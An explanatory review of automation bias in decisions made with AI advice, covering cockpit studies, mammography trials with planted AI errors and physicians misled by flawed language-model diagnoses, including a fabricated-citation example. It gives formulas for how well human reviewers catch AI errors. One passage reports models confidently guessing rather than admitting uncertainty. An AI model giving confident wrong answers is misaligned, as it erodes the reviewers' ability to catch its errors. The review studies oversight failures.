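# Overconfidence, fatigue and time pressure in decisions made with AI advice

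## How AI advice changes a person's decision, and how to tell whether it helps

A loan officer reads an application from a small business whose income swings from month to month. The swings look legitimate, and the officer thinks the owner will probably repay. A scoring program then labels the loan high-risk. The officer can keep or drop the first judgement, and signs the decision either way.

Doctors, judges, military analysts and programmers now make many decisions in which a program gives advice and a person has the last word. People and programs tend to err on different cases, so each could in principle correct the other. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured the potential gain on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. On 12.7% of them, a committee of three people without help was right and the AI model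 Sonnet was wrong. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the committee or the model had it would have raised accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%. People working with AI seldom achieve that gain in practice. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, cited by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that they did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Overconfidence, fatigue and time pressure are among the suspected reasons.

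### Shortcuts, anchors and misplaced confidence

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that saves effort and usually works, but leads to predictable errors. For example, a driver who refuels only when the warning light comes on, and never works out the mileage, may run out of fuel if the light fails.

Automation bias is the same habit applied to a machine's output, which the person uses instead of finding and weighing evidence themselves. A commission error is following machine advice that is wrong, as when the loan officer turns down a sound applicant because of the high-risk label. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the officer approves a loan based on forged accounts that the program failed to catch.

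Anchoring is the influence of the first number or answer a person sees. A loan officer who starts from a program's score may read every page of the application and still end up too close to that score. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure this influence as the weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moves toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between their initial estimate and the advice.

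Overconfidence means being surer of a judgement, one's own or the AI's, than its accuracy warrants. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A loan officer who says she is 90% sure about each of a hundred loans, but is right about seventy, is badly calibrated. Good calibration is not enough to catch an AI's errors. Someone who is 80% sure in every case and right in 80% of them is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which judgements are wrong. To correct the AI, a person needs to be more doubtful in the cases where its advice is bad. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this ability metacognitive sensitivity.

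Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured these behaviours. They warn against inferring them from trust questionnaires, since a person may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, so the evidence on professionals is thin.

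### Automation bias in the cockpit

Aviation faced this problem decades before AI advice reached clinics and courts. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) published a warning that airliners' computers had become so reliable that pilots were now monitoring displays for faults that almost never occurred. People are poor at this kind of monitoring, and the publication linked this weakness to accidents and near accidents, particularly when combined with fatigue.

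In 1992 Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who worked with NASA, tested pilots with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist told them to shut down the wrong engine, while other cockpit instruments showed which one was burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Six years later, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, gave the standard definition of automation bias as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In that paper's experiment, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

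A laboratory experiment from the same research programme made it possible to measure both the benefits and harms of an automated aid. In the experiment, described in Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, 80 students flew eight simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Half had an aid that reported events and showed which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

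Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who made the most errors tended to feel that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for monitoring. The aided group was still right more often overall, on 88.67 events out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right about most events and its help on those outweighed the harm from its errors.

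Skitka then tested some remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference to commission or omission errors, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction. Telling students about both kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

Researchers had meanwhile separately studied complacency, the tendency of people supervising a machine to detect fewer of its malfunctions than people doing the work by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, joined complacency and automation bias in one theory based on attention. In their account, complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Later work on prescribing and on reading heart traces found automation bias even in people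 with only one task to do.

### Failing to look, and following the machine anyway

The 1998 definition describes someone who does not check. A person can also check, see that the machine is probably wrong, and follow it anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when the user never consults contrary evidence that was within easy reach, and strong automation bias when the user has considered that evidence and still follows the machine. The loan officer with the unusual applicant is one of their hypothetical examples of the strong form. In their version, the officer knows that the program learned from data with too few people of irregular income, but defers to its label because it has generally been accurate.

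The two forms call for different remedies. Making the evidence easier to see should help a person who did not look at it, but it does little for a person who looked and then trusted the machine more.

Skitka's evidence supports the weak form. In a further experiment, 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer indicated a fault in one engine while the gauges indicated a fault in the other. After learning exactly how reliable each source was, they chose which engine to shut down. On average they showed no preference for the computer and went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than seeing them and discounting them.

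Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues that supports the strong form. Players first judged from a partner's record how likely the partner was to cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% went on to cooperate themselves, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from an expert. This is compatible with Skitka's results because Skitka's students were given figures for the reliability of both sources, which few people at work ever have.

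One objection is that someone unsure of their own judgement is sensible to defer to a system that is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is well placed only if it tracks what the system can do, however confident the user feels. That answer works for the loan officer, who knows a specific reason to doubt this label. It is weaker when the user has no such reason, because deferring to the more accurate party then gives the best chance of being right. One wrong acceptance is therefore weak evidence of misplaced trust, which has to be judged over many cases. Jovchevski and colleagues also don't count an error as operator bias if the workload left no reasonable chance to check. They consider it misuse of the system when an organisation sets an impossible pace.

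### Two tests of success

Accuracy here means the share of decisions that are right. The first test of success is whether the person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone. If they are not, the person's review adds no accuracy and may reduce it, though there may be legal or moral reasons to keep it. The second test, usually easier to pass, is whether the pair is at least as accurate as the person alone. A hospital that fails the second test would make more accurate decisions without the AI. Campagner and colleagues use the word "synergy" only for pairs that are more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone.

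How often people follow the AI does not determine the result of either test. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a simple demonstration for yes-or-no decisions.

If an AI is right 66.7% of the time and a person follows its advice 66.7% of the time, the accuracy of their final decisions can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of the advice the person rejects.

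Three quantities settle it. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the person's accuracy on cases where the AI is right, and *s* the catch rate, meaning the share of the AI's errors after which the person's final decision is nevertheless right. Then

**pair accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·s**

The first term counts right advice that the person accepts, and the second counts wrong advice that the person corrects. Human oversight, the practice of making a person responsible for noticing and correcting an AI system's errors, depends on *s*.

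Suppose a person has an unaided accuracy of 0.80, the AI has an accuracy of 0.90, and the person keeps 96% of the AI's right answers (*r* = 0.96). In 1,000 cases the AI is right 900 times, and the person keeps 864 of those answers and changes 36 to wrong ones. The AI is wrong in the other 100 cases. If the person corrects 40 of these errors, the total is 904 right decisions, four more than the AI alone would get. Correcting only 20 gives 884, which is 16 fewer than the AI alone.

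| AI accuracy *a* | *r* | Catch rate *s* | Pair | AI alone | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.904 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.884 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.656 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

In the last row the AI has got worse, perhaps because a hospital has started using it on a new group of patients, but the person still reviews it in the same way. The pair now scores 0.656, which is better than the AI alone but far below the 0.80 the person would have scored without it.

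The AI accuracy at which the pair only matches the person alone follows from setting the formula equal to 0.80 and solving for *a*:

**break-even a = (0.80 − s) / (r − s)**

With *s* at 0.20, this minimum is 0.60/0.76, or about 0.79. Below that, the advice does net harm. The pair also beats the AI alone only if *a* is less than s/(1 − r + s), which is about 0.83 here. So a person who catches a fifth of the AI's errors will, with its advice, be more accurate than either alone only if the AI's accuracy is between 0.79 and 0.83. Doubling the catch rate to 0.40 widens that range to 0.71–0.91.

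The calculation holds *r* and *s* fixed while the AI changes. Real users may notice that a system is failing and become more careful, or they may not notice, and we can only find out by observing them. The calculation also weights every error equally, though a missed cancer and a needless biopsy are very different mistakes.

### What experiments have measured

The formula fits real data. In the table below, the flight simulator figures come from Skitka's averages, and the three clinical rows come from case counts that Campagner and colleagues published. The doctors in those clinical studies recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The last row shows the group that received the most detailed advice in an experiment where Mishra and colleagues asked people whether used cars were overpriced.

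| Task | *a* | *r* | *s* | Pair | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Knee scans | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Used-car prices | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.67 | not measured |

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical studies. Doctors with AI advice did better than doctors alone in all seven, but they also beat the AI in only three. The seven orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays were the only group that clearly beat both the AI and their own unaided work. They caught 86% of the AI's errors and corrected some cases in which both they and the AI had at first been wrong.

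They attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. The counts only partly fit that explanation. The radiologists reading knee scans caught two thirds of the AI's errors, but under-reliance held them back. In 238 cases they began with a wrong diagnosis, saw the right one from the AI and kept their own. The doctors reading heart traces both under-relied and over-relied on the AI, catching under a third of its errors. Measuring only the combined accuracy of doctor and AI would not reveal this difference.

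Average accuracy can rise while oversight gets worse. A one-point rise in *r* increases average accuracy as much as a rise of *a*/(1 − *a*) points in *s*, the catch rate. That is three points for an AI that is right 75% of the time and nine for one that is right 90% of the time. When people pricing cars saw a plain verdict from the AI, *r* was 67.8% and the catch rate was 43.8%. Adding separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with written reasons for each, raised *r* to 77.4% and lowered the catch rate to 35.4%. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, mostly because people agreed with the AI more often. The statistical evidence is stronger for the rise in *r* than for the fall in the catch rate.

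Shi and colleagues found a larger shift of the same kind. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees without help were right 36.7% of the time, while committees that chose from a list of AI-generated answers were right 20.6% of the time. Gains on the other questions nearly made up for this, so overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. The comparison was observational, and it scored people against the model's separate answers to the same questions, which were not always the advice they saw. The average can mislead, since the committees' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% on a set of dangerous plans for AI agents but rose on safe plans.

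### How overconfidence, haste and tiredness might act

Each of these pressures could change *r* or *s*, and not always in the expected direction. People overconfident in their own judgement should reject good advice, which lowers *r*, while overconfidence in the AI should lower *s*. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether faces were real, using guidance that was right only half the time. Those with more positive attitudes to AI did worse when the guidance was labelled as coming from AI, which hints that overconfidence in the AI can lower *s*. Time pressure leaves less time for checking, which might lower *s*, but a hurried person may also ignore the advice and keep their first impression. The earlier research reviewed in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*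 (2023) found that time pressure can raise or lower reliance, depending on the task and on when the pressure begins. Fatigue, the decline in performance over hours of work, should do most harm when the AI flags nothing and the person has to find the problem unprompted. Repetition can reduce attention even in someone well rested. Alert fatigue, which sets in after many false warnings, would lower *r* because people start to dismiss true warnings as well. People who have approved many harmless requests can develop approval fatigue, which would lower *s* because they approve the dangerous request as well.

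## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI: planted errors and a national trial

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and radiologists judge how suspicious it looks. Many use the standard BI-RADS scale, where 1 means normal, 3 means a finding that is probably harmless and 5 means one that is very probably cancer. The boundaries between neighbouring categories are not sharp, but the choice between them can decide whether a woman has a biopsy.

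In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen every suggestion. They made the first ten correct to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Readers | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Wrong suggestions corrected, out of 12 |
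|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers gave the correct grade more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Over 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions, these rates give an overall accuracy of about 62%, 64% and 71% for the three groups, from least to most experienced, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion.

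Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the study's index of this upward bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a clinic, ratings that are too high would lead to needless tests and worry, while ratings that are too low could lead to missed cancers.

### Anchoring, or trust?

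Anchoring is one likely explanation. A radiologist who sees "4" beside an image starts from 4 and looks for reasons to change it. Because there is no sharp boundary between neighboring categories, a suggestion that is off by one rarely looks absurd.

The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct. A system with a true accuracy of 70% would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time, so readers had good reason to think the AI was more reliable than its later suggestions turned out to be. Those who began to defer to it were being reasonable, but they were wrong to keep relying on its early record when the mammogram supported a different reading.

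Dratsch's experiment can't separate the two explanations, but a later one gives a hint. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with a real AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of its recommendations by one category. When the advice came first, the radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1% of the altered cases. When it came after their own reading, they gave up a correct first assessment for the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. If anchoring were the main cause, reading first should have helped more, so trust in the AI probably mattered a good deal, though six readers are too few to settle the question.

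In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane still advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. The study gives that advice only weak support. Heatmaps showing which areas of the image led to the AI's output helped more, roughly halving both error rates, although the readers saw them only in the last of three rounds.

### What planted errors cannot show

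The radiologists in Dratsch's study never graded mammograms without AI suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If these readers would have scored 60% unaided, for instance, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40.

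Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that no patient depended on the answers. In Sánchez's view, the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate how much this matters in routine screening. A clinical trial can measure that overall effect.

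### The Swedish trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI system called Transpara could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to the usual double reading or to reading with AI.

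Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how radiologists read mammograms with Transpara, an AI system that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The riskiest 1% had an extra flag, and radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start but switched on the marks only after a first reading without them.

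So the AI changed the workflow as well as giving advice. Most examinations went from two readers to one, while the riskiest 7% kept two readers and had the AI's marks added. The trial compared this whole package with ordinary double reading, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from the sorting, the scores or the marks.

The researchers intended the scores to influence the radiologists, "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is unlikely, and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is likely. The scores were informative, since in the interim results radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 women with a score of 10 and in about one of every 5,000 with a score of 7 or below.

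The final results come from two papers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the numbers of cancers, false alarms and readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

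| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (roughly 82 cancers against 93), but chance could easily explain that difference. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in that rate. It did so, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

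The number of readings fell by 44% in both the interim and final results, but nobody timed the readings. Lång and colleagues estimated that the interim reduction would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming that each reading takes as long with AI as without it.

### What the trial did not measure

The trial recorded whether women with cancer were recalled, but not how radiologists responded when the AI was wrong. The extra flags give partial evidence of this. In the interim results, radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women whose examinations had an extra flag, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. They were therefore not approving whatever the AI flagged. Of the 189 women recalled, 136 had cancer and 53 did not. But the figures don't show how many of the 53 would have been recalled without the flag, or how many of the other 301 had a cancer that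 was found later.

Lång and colleagues concluded that the AI had not introduced a harmful automation bias, because the false alarm rate had not risen. That is reasonable evidence against one kind of commission error, in which a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the AI marked something. The false alarm rate does not measure omission errors, in which a radiologist passes over a cancer because the AI gave it a low score.

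The interval cancers are better evidence on omissions, and they did not increase. But radiologists could have missed more of the cancers that the AI scored low and still kept the total from rising by finding more of those it marked. To test this, researchers would have to compare how often radiologists with and without AI missed cancers that the AI scored low. The interim analysis could not make this comparison because the researchers had not run the AI on the control group's examinations.

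The trial also did not measure overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Most of its 16 radiologists were very experienced, and they did all the reading at one centre with one AI system.

### When the AI misses the cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made the comparison that the trial could not. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI system. Cameras tracked their eyes in both rounds. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked.

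The readers' median sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to between five and six. The readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. This is a simple form of automation bias, in which readers rely on the absence of an AI mark instead of searching the image themselves.

Readers did better with AI even on the healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% on their own. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it for recall on their own, but only two did with AI. The AI had put three marks on it, with suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. These low scores may have reassured the readers.

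The results could also mean that the readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second round. That would lower sensitivity and raise the share of healthy women cleared, even without automation bias. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against this explanation, because Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. But the changes were small, and every reader did the unaided round first.

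The same shift of attention can help when the AI is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support detected cancer more accurately, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient as long as the cancer is in one of the suspicious areas.

Radiologists do not always trust an AI more than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who were given a first opinion from an AI with those given one from a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

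### Why both results can be true

Dratsch and colleagues measured how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. The Swedish trial measured overall results, which also depend on how often the AI makes errors. If it makes few, a low catch rate does little damage.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the trial's version of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. If the same shares applied to the cancers in the trial's AI group, roughly four in five would get the top score.

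Suppose readers find 71% of the remaining fifth of cancers on their own but only 39% when the AI gives no strong warning, as in Taib's test. Overall sensitivity would then fall by about 6.4 percentage points. A gain of 8 points on the four fifths with a strong warning would offset that loss, and any larger gain would raise overall sensitivity. If the AI missed 30% of cancers, the gain needed to offset the loss would be nearly 14 points.

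The trial's higher sensitivity is therefore compatible with a catch rate as poor as the one in Taib's test, though the trial doesn't show that the rate was that poor. Its readers looked at each image before they saw any marks, which may have protected them. Taib's test was also unlike normal screening, because nearly a quarter of its cases were missed cancers. In normal screening, probably fewer than two in every 1,000 women have a cancer that the AI scores low, but the system's average benefit doesn't help those women.

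### How far experience protects

Experience partly protected readers from wrong suggestions in most of these studies. When wrong advice came first, the least experienced radiologists in Pesapane's study followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, but each group had only two members. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives a cleaner comparison, because the same doctors read the same brain scans with and without AI. False AI marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63.3% to 23.3%. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

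Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025), in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, found that AI support was also particularly helpful to the radiologists who performed worst without it. A hospital that gives AI to its junior staff can therefore expect larger benefits when the AI is right and larger harms when it is wrong.

Trust in AI can also raise a junior doctor's confidence without improving their judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not the mammogram's grade, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

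Experience seems to protect readers less when the AI fails to flag a cancer. Taib's readers were experienced, but they still missed many more of the cancers that the AI had missed. This fits the early cockpit research, in which more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Taib's study included no junior readers, who might have done even worse.

One reason may be the feedback radiologists get. They soon learn whether a woman they recalled because of a mark has cancer, but if they clear a woman whom the AI scored low, they may hear nothing for two years, if ever. Hernström and colleagues suggest that feedback on recalled women may have increased the Swedish radiologists' trust in the AI during the trial, which could help explain why the gain in cancers found grew from 20% in the interim results to 29% in the final ones. Such trust helps while the AI stays accurate, but Paola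 Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote the editorial on the Taib study that Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of mammograms representative of its own patients.

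## Doctors diagnosing with a language model: confident advice and misplaced confidence

A mammography system gives a radiologist a score or a mark on an image, while a language model such as ChatGPT gives a doctor a named diagnosis and reasons for it in fluent prose. Both the diagnosis and the reasons can be false. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes an example from a trial in Pakistan. The written case described a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse as the day went on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which has no cure, and supported this by citing an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity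 in the muscles, that the case did not include.

The researchers had planted this error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues, describes a trial they ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations for all six cases, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of them. Three doctors who did not know which group the answers came from scored them on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

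| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the harm per error, because only three of the second group's six cases contained a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference in the cases with errors would be twice the average, or about 23 points in the reasoning score and 29 in correct diagnoses. If the cases with errors were also no harder than the rest, physicians in the second group would have diagnosed roughly 62% of them correctly.

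But not all of them saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If those who didn't consult it did as well as the group given error-free advice, the physicians who read the flawed advice caught only about half of its errors.

### What the trial leaves open

Because all the physicians took the course, the trial can't show whether, or how much, it helped them handle flawed advice. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to take the course or not, then giving both groups the same flawed advice. The trial does show that physicians were still vulnerable to such advice after 20 hours of training.

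Like Dratsch's mammogram experiment, the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether these physicians would have done better alone.

Neither of the trial's outcomes measured how sure the physicians were. The trial's registration on MedPath lists "overconfidence in technological solutions" as a possible cause of automation bias, but it also lists time pressure and fatigue. These physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. The evidence for overconfidence therefore comes from other studies.

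### From fluent text to less checking

A language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. The model gives each possible answer a probability, but the reader normally sees only the words. The reader may therefore take confident wording and plentiful detail as signs that the answer is probably right. Someone who feels nearly certain has little reason to spend time checking, and so may miss the error.

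Checking AI advice also takes effort. According to a brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental workload, and clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit.

Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias but found no study that tested this directly. There is better evidence on how a model's text affects readers' certainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues recorded the probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The experiments involved 301 people in total and used academic multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered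 by GPT-4o.

People overestimated how often the models were right. The models' own probabilities were also a better guide to which answers were right than people's judgments were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to open with words that matched the model's internal confidence, such as saying it was unsure, people overestimated the models less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

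Some of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many for which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people may reasonably have expected better. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to judge the answers, whereas doctors can compare a diagnosis with the symptoms. Neither point explains why length alone would raise confidence.

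### A worked example

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 medical questions, and its internal confidence is 90% on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40.

| Model's internal confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 26 |

A doctor reads 100 equally fluent answers and feels 90% sure of each. She expects 90 to be right, but only 74 are, so she is overconfident by 16 percentage points. She looks up only answers she is less than 80% sure of, so she looks up none and misses all 26 errors.

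Telling the doctor that the model is right 74% of the time would make her average confidence match its accuracy. But she would then be 74% sure of every answer and would have to look up all 100 to find the 26 errors. If the wording showed which 40 answers the model had low confidence in, she could look up only those and catch as many as 20 of the errors. She would still miss the other six, which the model gave with high confidence.

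*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

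The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, though the example above suggests that the case-by-case rating had the larger effect. The rating may also work less well outside an experiment. Other models can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but they may make the same mistakes that a language model makes on its own, in which case the rating would be green despite the error.

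Doctors would have fewer errors to catch if a model declined to answer instead of guessing. Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. In the firm's October tests, the figure was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A doctor who has learned how far to trust one model's definite answers can't assume that another model's answers deserve the same trust.

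### Surer, but not more often right

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked clinicians how sure they were of their decisions. The 21 participants, about half of whom had finished their medical training, read real children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Each participant judged four cases, two unaided and two with ADIS, a program that underlines sentences matching the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis.

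On a scale from 0 to 2, average confidence was 1.33 with ADIS and 1.09 without. If ADIS had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time (p = .058). This narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence for a rise in confidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The rise was mostly among trainees, whose average went from 0.70 to 1.15, while fully trained clinicians went from 1.45 to 1.50. Accuracy was no higher with ADIS (57.1%) than without it (66.7%), and the difference was well within the range of chance.

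| Correct decisions with ADIS | ADIS right | ADIS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Fully trained clinicians | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |
| All | 62.5% | 40.0% |

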